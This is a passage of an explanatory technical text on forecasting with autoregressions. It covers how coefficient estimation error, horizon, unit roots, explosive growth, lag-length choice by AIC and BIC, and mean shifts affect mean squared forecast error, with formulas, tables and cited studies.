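| 50 | 36σ | 0.009 | 0.32σ |
| 100 | 411σ | 0.0008 | 0.32σ |
| 200 | 54,000σ | 0.000006 | 0.32σ |

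The regression formula gives the same limit. The ratio of Y(T)² to ΣY(t−1)² is

β₁^(2T)A² / [A²β₁^(2T)/(β₁² − 1)] = β₁² − 1

This ratio shrinks towards zero as the sample grows in a stationary series or a random walk, but not in an explosive series, where old observations barely help to estimate the coefficient as precisely as the forecast requires. With β₁ = 1.05, the coefficient term is as large as in a stationary AR(1) that has no intercept and is estimated from about ten observations, however long the explosive series is.

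The expression for B also shows that the forecast goes wrong because least squares treats some of the latest shocks as growth. With β₁ = 1.05, a recent shock of +σ raises the estimated coefficient enough to make the next forecast about 0.1σ too high.

Published results agree with this derivation. Grillenzoni (1998), in *Forecasting unstable and nonstationary time series*, gives a formula based on Fuller and Hasza's work that covers any number of periods ahead. One step ahead, it reduces to

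MSFE = σ² + (β₁² − 1)σ² = β₁²σ²

The RMSFE is therefore β₁σ, so a series that grows by 5% per period has an RMSFE 5% above σ.

| β₁ | Coefficient term | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.02σ² | 1.01σ |
| 1.05 | 0.10σ² | 1.05σ |
| 1.10 | 0.21σ² | 1.10σ |
| 1.20 | 0.44σ² | 1.20σ |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.00σ² | 1.41σ |
| 1.50 | 1.25σ² | 1.50σ |

The coefficient term exceeds the shock term when β₁ is above √2. Such a series would more than double every two periods, which few real series could do for long. At more plausible growth rates, future shocks still cause most of the one-step error. Unlike with a stationary series, a longer sample does not reduce the coefficient term. With 10,000 observations, this term would be only 0.02% of σ² for a random walk fitted without an intercept, but still 10% for β₁ = 1.05.

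These limits apply once the series has had time to grow. With β₁ = 1.05, the random-walk value of 2σ²/T falls to the explosive limit of 0.10σ² at about T = 20. In much shorter samples, the series has barely begun to explode, and 2σ²/T is the better approximation. Beyond about T = 20, more data bring little improvement.

Adding an intercept does not change the limit. *Limit Theory for an Explosive Autoregressive Process* (Wang and Yu, 2013) shows that the estimated intercept is approximately normal in large samples even if the shocks are not. The intercept estimate averages over many dates, so its contribution to the coefficient term shrinks like σ²/T. The slope estimate depends mainly on a few early and late shocks, so its distribution still depends on theirs in large samples.

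Grillenzoni fits an explosive model to a well-known series, the monthly number of passengers on US international flights from 1949 to 1960. The model relates each month's number to that of the same month a year earlier, with a coefficient of 1.118. The standard model for these data, by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, instead takes logarithms and differences. In forecasts of up to 12 months ahead, starting at the end of 1958, the explosive model had smaller percentage errors. But the coefficients appear to come from the full sample, which includes the forecast months, so this was not a true out-of-sample test.

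For the airline series, the coefficient term should be much smaller than (1.118² − 1)σ² = 0.25σ², because all twelve calendar months help to estimate the same annual coefficient. The sum of squared lags is about twelve times as large as it would be with one observation a year, so estimating the coefficient adds only about 0.25σ²/12, or 2% of the shock term, to the one-month-ahead MSFE.

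## Forecasts several periods ahead

A forecaster can use an autoregression to predict more than one period ahead by applying the one-step equation repeatedly. To forecast inflation four quarters ahead, the forecaster first predicts the next quarter, then treats that prediction as data to predict the quarter after it, and so on. The result is a plug-in forecast, which some researchers call an iterated forecast.

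The MSFE still has a shock term and a coefficient term. The shock term grows with the horizon because more shocks occur before the date being forecast. The coefficient term can grow or shrink, depending on how persistent the series is and whether the forecaster also has to estimate its mean.

### A stationary AR(1)

Take an AR(1) without an intercept. Substituting repeatedly for the lagged value gives

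Y(T+h) = β₁^h Y(T) + u(T+h) + β₁u(T+h−1) + … + β₁^(h−1)u(T+1)

The plug-in forecast is b₁^h Y(T), so its error is

[u(T+h) + β₁u(T+h−1) + … + β₁^(h−1)u(T+1)] − (b₁^h − β₁^h)Y(T)

All the shocks in the square brackets come after date T, so the cross term vanishes for the same reason as it does one step ahead. If the shocks have constant variance, the shock term is

σ²(1 + β₁² + … + β₁^(2(h−1))) = σ²(1 − β₁^(2h))/(1 − β₁²)

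It rises towards σ²/(1 − β₁²), the variance of the series.

For the coefficient term, suppose that b₁ is close to β₁. Then

b₁^h − β₁^h ≈ hβ₁^(h−1)(b₁ − β₁)

The factor h appears because the forecaster uses the wrong coefficient h times. Each use adds an error, and the other h − 1 steps multiply that error by β₁ each. Since b₁ has a variance of about (1 − β₁²)/T, the variance of b₁^h is about h²β₁^(2(h−1))(1 − β₁²)/T, which is also the value that Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, obtain. Multiplying by the variance of the series gives

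coefficient term ≈ h²β₁^(2(h−1))σ²/T

The table shows both terms for β₁ = 0.9 and T = 100, as multiples of σ². The last two columns are for a forecaster who also estimates an intercept.

| h | Shock term | Coefficient term | Share of shock term | Coefficient term with intercept | Share of shock term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 0.108 | 3.1% | 0.275 | 8.0% |
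| 10 | 4.62 | 0.150 | 3.2% | 0.574 | 12.4% |
| 20 | 5.19 | 0.073 | 1.4% | 0.845 | 16.3% |
| 40 | 5.26 | 0.004 | 0.1% | 0.975 | 18.5% |

Without an intercept, the coefficient term rises and then falls as h increases. At short horizons the factor h² dominates, as the same mistake accumulates over more steps. At long horizons β₁^(2(h−1)) dominates. The true and estimated coefficients both imply a forecast close to zero, so the difference between them hardly matters. The coefficient term grows until h reaches β₁/(1 − β₁), which is 9 in this example. Relative to the shock term, it peaks slightly earlier, at 3.4% when h = 8. If β₁ is 0.5 or less, the coefficient term never exceeds its one-step value.

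An unusual latest value makes the coefficient term larger at every horizon. If the latest value is three standard deviations from the mean and the coefficient was estimated from earlier, ordinary data, that term's share at h = 10 is nine times as large, or 29%.

### Estimating the mean

An intercept changes the long-horizon result because the forecast no longer approaches a known value. It approaches the estimated mean of the series, and the error in that mean does not fade with the horizon. Magnus and Pesaran give the amount that an estimated intercept adds to the MSFE in a large sample:

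[(1 − β₁^h)/(1 − β₁)]² σ²/T

As h grows, this tends to σ²/[(1 − β₁)²T], which is the variance of the sample mean. Dividing by the variance of the series gives the long-horizon ratio of the coefficient term to the shock term:

(1 + β₁)/[(1 − β₁)T]

With T = 100, the ratio is 1% for β₁ = 0, 3% for β₁ = 0.5 and 19% for β₁ = 0.9. Neighbouring values of a persistent series are so similar that 100 observations with β₁ = 0.9 contain only as much information about the mean as roughly five independent observations. For β₁ = 0.9, the RMSFE is therefore 9% above its known-coefficient value at long horizons, compared with 1% one step ahead.

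Magnus and Pesaran's exact calculations show the same pattern in a short sample. The next table gives the percentage by which the exact RMSFE exceeds the RMSFE with known coefficients for an AR(1) with an intercept and T = 19.

| β₁ | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 7.6% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.1% | 11.6% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.99 | 7.5% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 15.2% |

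The large-sample formula works reasonably well for β₁ = 0.9. Four steps ahead, it gives a coefficient term of 1.07σ², compared with the exact value of 1.12σ². For β₁ = 0.99, it gives 1.61σ², but the exact value is only 1.27σ². The section on random walks below explains this gap.

In the first row, where β₁ = 0, the MSFE falls from 1.11σ² one step ahead to 1.05σ² four steps ahead, so the more distant forecast is, surprisingly, slightly more accurate. The shock term is σ² at every horizon because each value is the mean plus its own shock. The estimated slope, however, is rarely exactly zero, so the one-step forecast responds to the latest value when it should not. At longer horizons the forecaster raises that slope to a higher power, which nearly removes the response and leaves little estimation error besides that in the mean.

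In the 1970s, the econometricians Schmidt and Baillie developed an approximation that covers both sources of error. Ericsson and Marquez find that it helps to explain such declines. They report that, for dynamics typical of econometric models, the MSFE often peaks between one and twelve periods ahead. The decline can be too small to matter. With β₁ = 0.9, T = 100 and no intercept, the formulas above imply that the MSFE peaks 26 periods ahead, at only 0.2% above its long-run value.

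Longer horizons also require more data for the average squared error to be finite. Magnus and Pesaran prove that, with an intercept and normal shocks, a forecast h periods ahead needs a sample of at least T = 2h + 2 usable observations. For a forecast 12 months ahead, that is 26. In smaller samples, slope estimates well above 1 are rare, but their twelfth powers are so large that the average squared error is infinite.

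### Several lags

With several lags, let ψ(j) be the effect of a one-unit shock on the series j periods later. In an AR(1), ψ(j) = β₁^j. The shock term is

σ²[1 + ψ(1)² + … + ψ(h−1)²]

The coefficient term is harder to derive, because the weights in an h-step forecast are complicated products of the one-step coefficients. *Asymptotic Mean Square Prediction Error for an Autoregressive Model with Estimated Coefficients* (Yamamoto, 1976) derived a manageable large-sample expression for the MSFE more than one step ahead. As with one lag, the method approximates the change in the h-step weights by a linear function of the errors in the one-step coefficients.

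Ing (2003), in *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes*, derived the terms of order 1/T for forecasts of the observed series itself, not an independent copy. Two steps ahead, for a correct stationary model with k lags and no intercept, the coefficient term is

[(k + 2)β₁² + k − 1 + βₖ²]σ²/T

Here βₖ is the coefficient on the last lag. For an AR(1), k = 1 and βₖ = β₁, so the formula reduces to 4β₁²σ²/T, as before. The two-step value depends on the true coefficients, unlike the one-step value of kσ²/T. With two lags, the one-step value is 2σ²/T, while the two-step value is close to σ²/T if both coefficients are near zero and 4.4σ²/T if β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = −0.4.

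### Random walks and other series with unit roots

In a random walk, no shock fades, so the shock term h periods ahead is hσ². The coefficient error does not fade either. When β₁ = 1, the approximation for the power becomes

b₁^h − 1 ≈ h(b₁ − 1)

The one-step coefficient term of a random walk fitted without an intercept is 2σ²/T, so the h-step term is about 2h²σ²/T. Dividing by the shock term gives

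coefficient term / shock term ≈ 2h/T

The ratio grows in proportion to the horizon. With 100 observations, it is 2% one step ahead and 20% ten steps ahead, raising the RMSFE by 1% and 10% respectively. For a stationary series with β₁ = 0.9, the ratio at ten steps was only 3%.

The same reasoning applies if the forecaster estimates an intercept. When h is small relative to T, nearly the same error enters each of the h predicted changes, so the square of their total error grows like h². The ratio is then about 3h/T for a random walk without drift and 4h/T for one with drift. A forecaster who assumes the unit root and estimates only the drift does better. The forecast adds h times the average past change to the latest value, so the coefficient term is h²σ²/T and the ratio is h/T.

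Ing, Lin and Yu (2009), in *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions*, extend the result to models with one unit root and several lags, without an intercept. The unit root contributes

2σ²[1 + ψ(1) + … + ψ(h−1)]²/T

and the other coefficients contribute a separate part that resembles the coefficient term of a stationary model. For a random walk every ψ(j) is 1, so the sum in brackets is h.

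Suppose the change in US inflation truly follows the AR(1) with a coefficient of −0.238, and T = 172. A one-point shock then raises inflation by 0.76 points after one quarter, 0.82 after two and 0.81 after three, so the sum in brackets is 3.39 for a forecast four quarters ahead. The table gives the coefficient term as a share of the shock term for three ways of making the forecast.

| Model | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
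|---|---|---|
| AR(2) for inflation, no intercept | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| AR(1) for the change, no intercept | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| AR(1) for the change, with intercept | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Nearly all of the 4.7% comes from estimating the unit root. Assuming the unit root removes that part, but estimating an intercept brings some of it back. An intercept in the equation for the change implies a trend in inflation, and an error in the trend accumulates every quarter. A forecaster who sees no reason for inflation to trend up or down can leave the intercept out.

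### When the horizon is a large fraction of the sample

For a random walk without an intercept, the ratio 2h/T equals 1 when the horizon is half the length of the sample. The approximation behind this ratio fails at such long horizons, so the exact number is unreliable. But the terms for future shocks and coefficient error are still of the same order whenever the horizon is a fixed fraction of the sample, as the formula implies. More data therefore don't make coefficient error negligible if the horizon grows in proportion to the sample.

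The linear approximation fails because a small error in b₁ becomes large after many multiplications. Suppose T = 100, the true coefficient is 1 and the estimate is 0.97, which would not be unusual for a sample of this size. Ten periods ahead, the true forecast weight on the latest value is 1 and the estimated weight is 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, close to the linear approximation of 0.70. Fifty periods ahead, the estimated weight is 0.22, but the linear approximation is −0.50.

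Estimates below 1 add less error to the forecast than the formula implies, since a power of 0.97, for example, can't fall below zero. Estimates above 1 add more error than it implies. Underestimates are more common for a random walk, so the formula tends to overstate the coefficient term in a typical sample. Magnus and Pesaran's exact values for β₁ = 0.99 and T = 19 illustrate this, because a series with this coefficient is almost a random walk over 19 periods.

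| h | Coefficient term as a share of shock term, 3h/T | Exact share for β₁ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 32% | 22% |
| 3 | 47% | 28% |
| 4 | 63% | 33% |

At four steps, when the horizon is a fifth of the sample, the formula gives nearly twice the correct value.

Several econometricians have replaced the linear approximation with a theory in which the horizon and the sample grow together. If h = rT, then

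b₁^h ≈ exp[r × T(b₁ − 1)]

For a random walk, b₁ − 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so T(b₁ − 1) stays random in samples of any size. The weight on the latest value is therefore random and does not converge to its true value of 1.

*The Behavior of Forecast Errors from a Nearly Integrated AR(1) Model* (1999) applies this approach to a series with a coefficient close to 1 and no drift. The forecast error is approximately the sum of a normal part, which corresponds to the future shocks, and an independent non-normal part, which corresponds to the coefficient error that enters through the exponential above. The non-normal part casts doubt on using a normal distribution for the total.

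In vector autoregressions the problem extends to the estimated size of the forecast error. Phillips (1995), in *Impulse Response and Forecast Error Variance Asymptotics in Nonstationary VAR's*, shows that, with roots at or near 1, the estimated effects of shocks at long horizons tend to random values instead of the true effects. The estimated variance of the best possible forecast also tends to be too small. The random walk with an estimate of 0.97 shows why. Fifty periods ahead, the true shock term is 50σ², but the formula for a stationary series gives

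σ²(1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.97²) = 16σ²

A forecaster who relied on this estimate would expect a typical miss of 4σ, when the shocks alone imply 7σ. The forecast would be less accurate, and the forecaster would be too confident in it.

Phillips finds that both problems disappear in large samples if the forecaster imposes the right number of unit roots on the system, or estimates that number consistently. Stock (1996), in *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons*, considers forecasts four years ahead from 20 to 40 years of data, so the horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of the sample. Testing for a unit root before choosing the model may not overcome the problem, even with an efficient test, and the forecasts can still have a large RMSFE and very wide prediction intervals. This is compatible with Phillips's result, because forecasters often can't tell from a sample of this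 length whether a coefficient is 1 or slightly below it, and so may impose the wrong number of unit roots.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, observe that this earlier work showed how the standard formulas fail but did not offer a constructive alternative. They study forecasts of a series' average over a long future period, such as US growth over the next 10 to 75 years. In one example, the data run from 1947 to 2014 and the forecast covers the next 32 years, so h/T is about 0.5.

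The coefficient term is large even in the simplest version of this problem, where annual growth rates are uncorrelated. The average of the next h shocks then has variance σ²/h, and the sample mean has variance σ²/T. The second variance is h/T, or about 0.5, times the first, so estimating the mean raises the RMSFE by 22%. Müller and Watson also allow average growth to drift or to revert slowly, which makes the future harder to predict. They summarize the data by the sample mean and twelve weighted averages that capture slow movements, because quarterly fluctuations can be a misleading guide to movements over decades. Their ranges also reflect uncertainty about how persistent those movements are.

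### Explosive series

Coefficient error accumulates fastest in an explosive series. For an AR(1) without an intercept and with β₁ above 1, the one-step coefficient term tends to (β₁² − 1)σ² as the sample grows. The estimate b₁ becomes extremely precise, so the linear approximation works at any fixed horizon, and the h-step term is

h²β₁^(2(h−1))(β₁² − 1)σ²

For a forecast h periods ahead, the shock term is σ²(β₁^(2h) − 1)/(β₁² − 1). With β₁ = 1.05, the coefficient term is 10% of the shock term one period ahead, 94% seven periods ahead and 113% eight periods ahead. From eight periods onward, coefficient error contributes more to forecast error than future shocks do, however long the sample.

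### Plug-in and direct forecasts

A forecaster can avoid raising b₁ to a power by making direct forecasts, which use a separate regression for each horizon. Each one regresses the value h periods ahead on current and past values. For an AR(1) at h = 2, the forecaster regresses Y(t+2) on Y(t) and multiplies the slope by Y(T). The slope estimates β₁² directly.

The two forecasts are identical one step ahead. At longer horizons, they have the same shock term if the model is correct, so only the coefficient terms differ. For an AR(1) without an intercept at h = 2, Ing's formulas give

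- plug-in: 4β₁²σ²/T
- direct: (1 + 3β₁²)σ²/T

The difference is (1 − β₁²)σ²/T, which is positive for any stationary series. If β₁ = 0, the plug-in forecast uses the square of a small estimate, which is even smaller, while the direct forecast has the usual error of a regression coefficient. The two formulas converge only as |β₁| approaches 1.

At longer horizons, Ing's general formula for the direct forecast of an AR(1) becomes

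[1 + 3β₁² + 5β₁⁴ + … + (2h − 1)β₁^(2(h−1))]σ²/T

The first h odd numbers add up to h², so the plug-in value of h²β₁^(2(h−1)) is the same sum with every power of β₁ replaced by the smallest one. The plug-in forecast therefore has the smaller coefficient term at every horizon beyond the first. The table gives each coefficient term as a share of the shock term for β₁ = 0.9 and T = 100.

| h | Plug-in | Direct |
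|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 8.9% |

The direct coefficient term keeps growing because the regression has to estimate a slope that is nearly zero. The regression's errors for neighbouring dates also contain many of the same shocks, so the sample holds less independent information than its length suggests.

Chevillon and Hendry calculate instead that direct forecasts can be more accurate in large samples even when a stationary model is correct, if its slope is positive. Their result differs from Ing's because of how they calculate the variance of the direct estimate. They use a common weighting scheme that reduces the contribution of correlations between overlapping errors, and at h = 2 it counts only half of that contribution. Under their formula, the direct slope is more precise than the squared one whenever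 β₁ exceeds about 0.71. With the full contribution, the squared estimate is more precise for every stationary β₁, in agreement with Ing. Chevillon and Hendry note that earlier simulations with correct stationary models were unfavourable to direct forecasts.

The usual argument for direct forecasts is that they are less sensitive to a wrong model, such as one that omits important lags. But they can also be more accurate when the model is correct. Ing (2004), in *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order*, points out that a forecast several steps ahead sometimes needs fewer lags than a forecast one step ahead. In an AR(2), the three-step forecast gives Y(T−1) a weight of β₂(β₁² + β₂), which is zero if β₂ = −β₁². A direct forecast can then use one lag and one estimated coefficient, while a plug-in forecast still needs two of each.

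Ing simulated four models of this kind with normal shocks, using 20,000 replications and samples of 150 to 1,000 observations. The table gives the direct coefficient term divided by the plug-in coefficient term.

| β₁ | β₂ | Ratio, T = 150 | Ratio, T = 1,000 | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | −0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
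| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The direct forecast is better in the first two models and worse in the other two. The ranking changes at about β₂ = −0.55, so a forecaster who knew the right number of lags for each horizon would still not know which method to use.

These ratios leave out the shock term, which is the same for both methods. In the first model with T = 150, Ing's formulas imply that the direct forecast lowers the total MSFE by only 0.5%. In the last model, it raises the total by 0.4%. These cases are also special because real coefficients rarely satisfy β₂ = −β₁² exactly.

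Ing, Lin and Yu show that a unit root adds the same amount to the coefficient term for both methods, so for a simple random walk the two are equally accurate to first order. With more lags, the ranking depends on the stationary part of the model. In one family of four-lag models with a unit root, the direct forecast three steps ahead needs only three lags. It is more accurate than the other method for three of the nine parameter values they try and less accurate for the other six.

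### A comparison on US economic data

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, tested both methods on 171 monthly US series, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. Most of the data run from 1959 to 2002. They differenced the series that appeared to have unit roots. Then, for each month from January 1979, they estimated the models using only earlier data and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They used 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number between 0 and 12 chosen by the Akaike (AIC) or Bayes (BIC) information criterion.

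In the results, plug-in forecasts were mostly more accurate than direct forecasts. Theorists had tended to favour direct forecasts because a short autoregression is unlikely to be exactly right. The table gives the average ratio of the direct MSFE to the plug-in MSFE, so values above 1 favour plug-in forecasts.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
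| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| | AIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| All others (136) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| | AIC | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

For most series, the methods are almost equally accurate at three months, and the plug-in advantage grows with the horizon, as the theory predicts if coefficient error causes the difference. An average MSFE ratio of 1.11 corresponds to an RMSFE about 5% higher, but the gap was larger for some series. With 12 lags, the direct MSFE at 24 months was at least 29% higher than the plug-in MSFE for a tenth of the series.

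Prices, wages and money are the exception. With four lags, direct forecasts of these series have an MSFE 13% lower than plug-in forecasts at 12 months. The advantage disappears with 12 lags, which suggests that four were too few. The 12-lag plug-in model is also more accurate than the four-lag direct forecast, with an average MSFE at 12 months 20% below that of the four-lag plug-in model.

One of the four plug-in methods had the lowest MSFE for 70% of the 171 series at three months and 81% at 24 months, counting ties. Many of the series rise and fall together with the business cycle, so they are not independent tests. Marcellino and colleagues therefore simulated 200 data sets with similar links between the series, in which the plug-in model was correct. With 12 lags, the average direct forecast did worse in the real data than in nearly all of the simulations, at every horizon. So there is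 little sign that errors in the longer plug-in models offset their more precise coefficients. The simulations also did not reproduce the full gap between direct and plug-in forecasts, so something besides ordinary coefficient error probably added to it.

The gap was wider in models with more coefficients. In a second test, Marcellino and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of series and forecast each series from its own lags and those of its partner. With 12 lags, each equation then has 25 coefficients instead of 13. The direct MSFE at 24 months was on average 16% higher than the plug-in MSFE in this case, compared with 10% for forecasts from a single series.

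## Errors from wrong lag lengths and changing coefficients

Future shocks and errors in the estimated coefficients make up the whole MSFE only if the model has enough lags and its true coefficients stay the same. A large stationary sample nearly eliminates the estimation error, but not the error from missing lags or from true coefficients that change after estimation.

### The cost of too few lags

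Suppose the next value depends on many past values, perhaps infinitely many, but the forecaster fits only p lags. As the sample grows, the least-squares estimates approach the p-lag formula with the smallest MSFE, which is the best p-lag approximation. The average squared difference between its forecast and the oracle forecast is the approximation error, A(p). It depends on the series and on p, but not on the sample size. Adding the coefficient term gives

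MSFE ≈ σ² + A(p) + kσ²/T

Ing and Wei prove that, for stationary models without an intercept, where k = p, the ratio of the true excess over σ² to A(p) + kσ²/T tends to 1. When A(p) is much larger than the coefficient term, kσ²/T, the formula can therefore be accurate overall even if that term is wrong.

Omitting lags also adds an approximation error if the series has unit roots. Ing and colleagues show that in large samples the excess over σ² is then A(p) + (k + d²)σ²/T, where d is the number of unit roots, if the model has at least d lags. The approximation error depends mainly on recent shocks, while the error from estimating the unit roots depends mainly on older ones, so the two are nearly uncorrelated.

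Direct forecasts can also be more accurate at longer horizons when a model has too few lags. But in simulations in *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting* (Clements and Hendry, 2008), they were clearly better only when the model both estimated a unit root and ignored dependence on past shocks.

### When an extra lag is worth estimating

Take an AR(2) and a forecaster who is deciding whether to include the second lag. Let φ be the partial autocorrelation at lag two, which is the correlation between Y(t) and Y(t−2) after removing the effect of Y(t−1) from both. In an AR(2), φ equals β₂. Including the second lag multiplies the variance of the unpredicted part by 1 − φ², which brings it down to σ². Without that lag, the variance must have been σ²/(1 − φ²), so the approximation error is

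A(1) = σ²/(1 − φ²) − σ² = σ²φ²/(1 − φ²)

Estimating the extra coefficient adds about σ²/T to the mean squared forecast error. Omitting the second lag adds the same amount when φ² = 1/(T + 1), or when |φ| is about 1/√T. With 100 observations, including the lag improves the forecast on average if |φ| is above 0.1. If |φ| is smaller, including the lag makes the forecasts slightly worse, even when the true coefficient is not zero.

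Omitting a lag above this threshold can raise the MSFE much more than including one below it. If φ = 0.3 and T = 100, omitting the lag raises the MSFE by 9.9%, while estimating it raises the MSFE by 1%. At the same sample size, including a useless lag never raises the MSFE by more than about 1%.

Hendry (2008) derives a similar rule for longer horizons in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*. For an AR(1) without an intercept, estimating the slope gives a better forecast h periods ahead than setting it to zero only if the true slope is more than about h standard errors from zero. With T = 100, the threshold is 0.1 one period ahead and 0.37 four periods ahead. This is a weak argument for small models, because with a slope of 0.37 the latest value gets a weight of only 0.02 in the forecast four periods ahead.

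### How AIC and BIC choose the number of lags

The forecaster doesn't know φ and has to judge from the data. Residuals alone are no help, since adding a lag always makes the mean squared residual smaller or leaves it unchanged. AIC and BIC add a penalty for each coefficient:

AIC = ln(mean squared residual) + 2k/T

BIC = ln(mean squared residual) + k ln(T)/T

The forecaster calculates one of these for each number of lags, using the same dates each time, and picks the model with the lowest value.

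The 2 in AIC corrects for the mean squared residual understating the MSFE. With enough lags, the mean squared residual averages about σ²(1 − k/T) and the MSFE is about σ²(1 + k/T), so their logarithms differ by about 2k/T. AIC adds this difference to the logarithm of the mean squared residual to estimate the logarithm of the MSFE. Akaike's earlier final prediction error makes nearly the same correction by multiplying the mean squared residual.

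Under both AIC and BIC, the forecaster includes one extra lag if the square of its estimated partial autocorrelation is above a threshold. Including the lag lowers the logarithm of the mean squared residual by about that square. The AIC threshold is 2/T, twice the break-even value of 1/T, because the squared estimate is too high by about 1/T on average. The BIC threshold is ln(T)/T.

| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
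|---|---|---|---|
| True partial autocorrelation at break-even | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Estimate needed under AIC | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Estimate needed under BIC | 0.21 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| Chance of keeping a useless lag under AIC | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Chance of keeping a useless lag under BIC | 3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

If the true number of lags is finite, the chance that BIC picks that number tends to 1 as the sample grows. AIC lacks this property because its chance of keeping a useless lag does not fall to zero.

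But BIC also leads forecasters to drop more useful lags than AIC does. With T = 100 and φ = 0.15, omitting the lag adds 0.023σ² to the mean squared forecast error, while estimating its coefficient adds only 0.01σ². The estimate typically misses φ by about 0.1, so the forecaster would keep the lag roughly half the time under AIC and a quarter of the time under BIC.

AIC and BIC appear to give different lag lengths for the change in US inflation. In the AR(4), the coefficient on the fourth lag is 0.3 standard errors from zero, the third 1.9 and the second 4.0. With T = 172, a coefficient needs to be about 1.4 standard errors from zero for the lag to be kept under AIC, and about 2.3 under BIC. These estimates therefore suggest three lags under AIC and two under BIC.

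### Why the best number of lags grows with the sample

Including an extra lag reduces the approximation error by an amount that does not depend on the sample size T, but estimating its coefficient adds error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Weak lags that make forecasts worse in a small sample can therefore improve them in a larger one.

Take a series in which each value is the current shock minus 0.8 times the previous shock. It is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags, and its approximation error is

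A(p) = σ² × 0.36 × 0.64^(p+1) / (1 − 0.64^(p+1))

The table gives A(p) and the total excess over σ² when the forecaster estimates p coefficients and no intercept.

| Lags, p | Approximation error | Total excess, T = 100 | Total excess, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250σ² | 0.260σ² | 0.251σ² |
| 2 | 0.128σ² | 0.148σ² | 0.130σ² |
| 4 | 0.043σ² | 0.083σ² | 0.047σ² |
| 6 | 0.017σ² | 0.077σ² | 0.023σ² |
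| 8 | 0.007σ² | 0.087σ² | 0.015σ² |
| 10 | 0.003σ² | 0.103σ² | 0.013σ² |
| 12 | 0.001σ² | 0.121σ² | 0.013σ² |

The best number of lags is five or six with 100 observations and ten with 1,000, and it would be 16 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the sample adds about five lags, which matches Goldenshluger and Zeevi's formula for series whose coefficients decay exponentially. A forecaster who always used two lags would have an excess error of almost 0.13σ² no matter how much data arrived.

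In other series the approximation error falls more slowly, as a power of p. If it is roughly C/p², balancing it against pσ²/T gives a best p proportional to the cube root of T, so ten times as much data roughly doubles the best number of lags.

### How close AIC comes to the best choice

Shibata's 1980 theorem and Ing and Wei's extension to the observed series apply to cases like these, in which no finite number of lags is exactly right. In both results, the ratio of the excess MSFE of the model chosen by AIC to the lowest value of A(p) + kσ²/T for any number of lags up to the maximum considered tends to 1 as the sample grows.

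For the observed series, Ing and Wei also require A(p) + kσ²/T to rise fast enough on both sides of its minimum. This condition makes AIC unlikely to pick a number of lags far from the best one, and it holds for most standard models.

If the approximation error falls exponentially in p, any fixed penalty above 1 gives forecasts as good as a penalty of 2 in large samples. Ing and Wei show that 2 is better than any other fixed penalty if the error falls like a power of p.

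Convergence can be slow. Ing and Wei simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock, with 60 to 1,000 observations and up to √T lags. When the coefficients on the previous value and previous shock had opposite signs in their notation, the excess MSFE under AIC was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the best fixed number of lags, and this ratio hardly fell with more data. If the best excess were 0.077σ², as in the table above for T = 100, a ratio of 1.3 would raise the total MSFE by only about 2%.

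The worst ratio was 3.5, for a series of 60 observations in which the two effects nearly cancelled. It fell to 2.0 with 1,000 observations. Such a series is almost unpredictable, so a forecast using a single lag is already close to the oracle forecast. Its excess error is so small that even a few needless lags multiply it.

Ing and Wei also tried a much harder benchmark, the number of lags that would give the best forecast for each sample. Under AIC, the excess MSFE was about six times that of this benchmark with 60 observations and about 14 to 16 times with 1,000. These ratios are less worrying than they look because, with up to 31 candidate forecasts, one is usually very close to the oracle forecast by luck, and a forecaster can't know which.

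### A shift in the mean

Even with the right number of lags, forecasts can go badly wrong if the series changes. Suppose an AR(1) has fluctuated around a mean of m, and after date T the mean rises permanently by δ while the slope stays the same. The next value is

Y(T+1) = (m + δ) + β₁[Y(T) − (m + δ)] + u(T+1)

The forecaster still uses the old mean and, even with perfect knowledge of the old coefficients, predicts m + β₁[Y(T) − m]. Subtracting this forecast leaves an error of

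(1 − β₁)δ + u(T+1)

The shift adds (1 − β₁)²δ² to the MSFE. With β₁ = 0.5 and δ = 2σ, this equals σ², the same as the shock term. The coefficient term with 100 observations is 0.02σ². The shift raises the RMSFE by 41% in this case.

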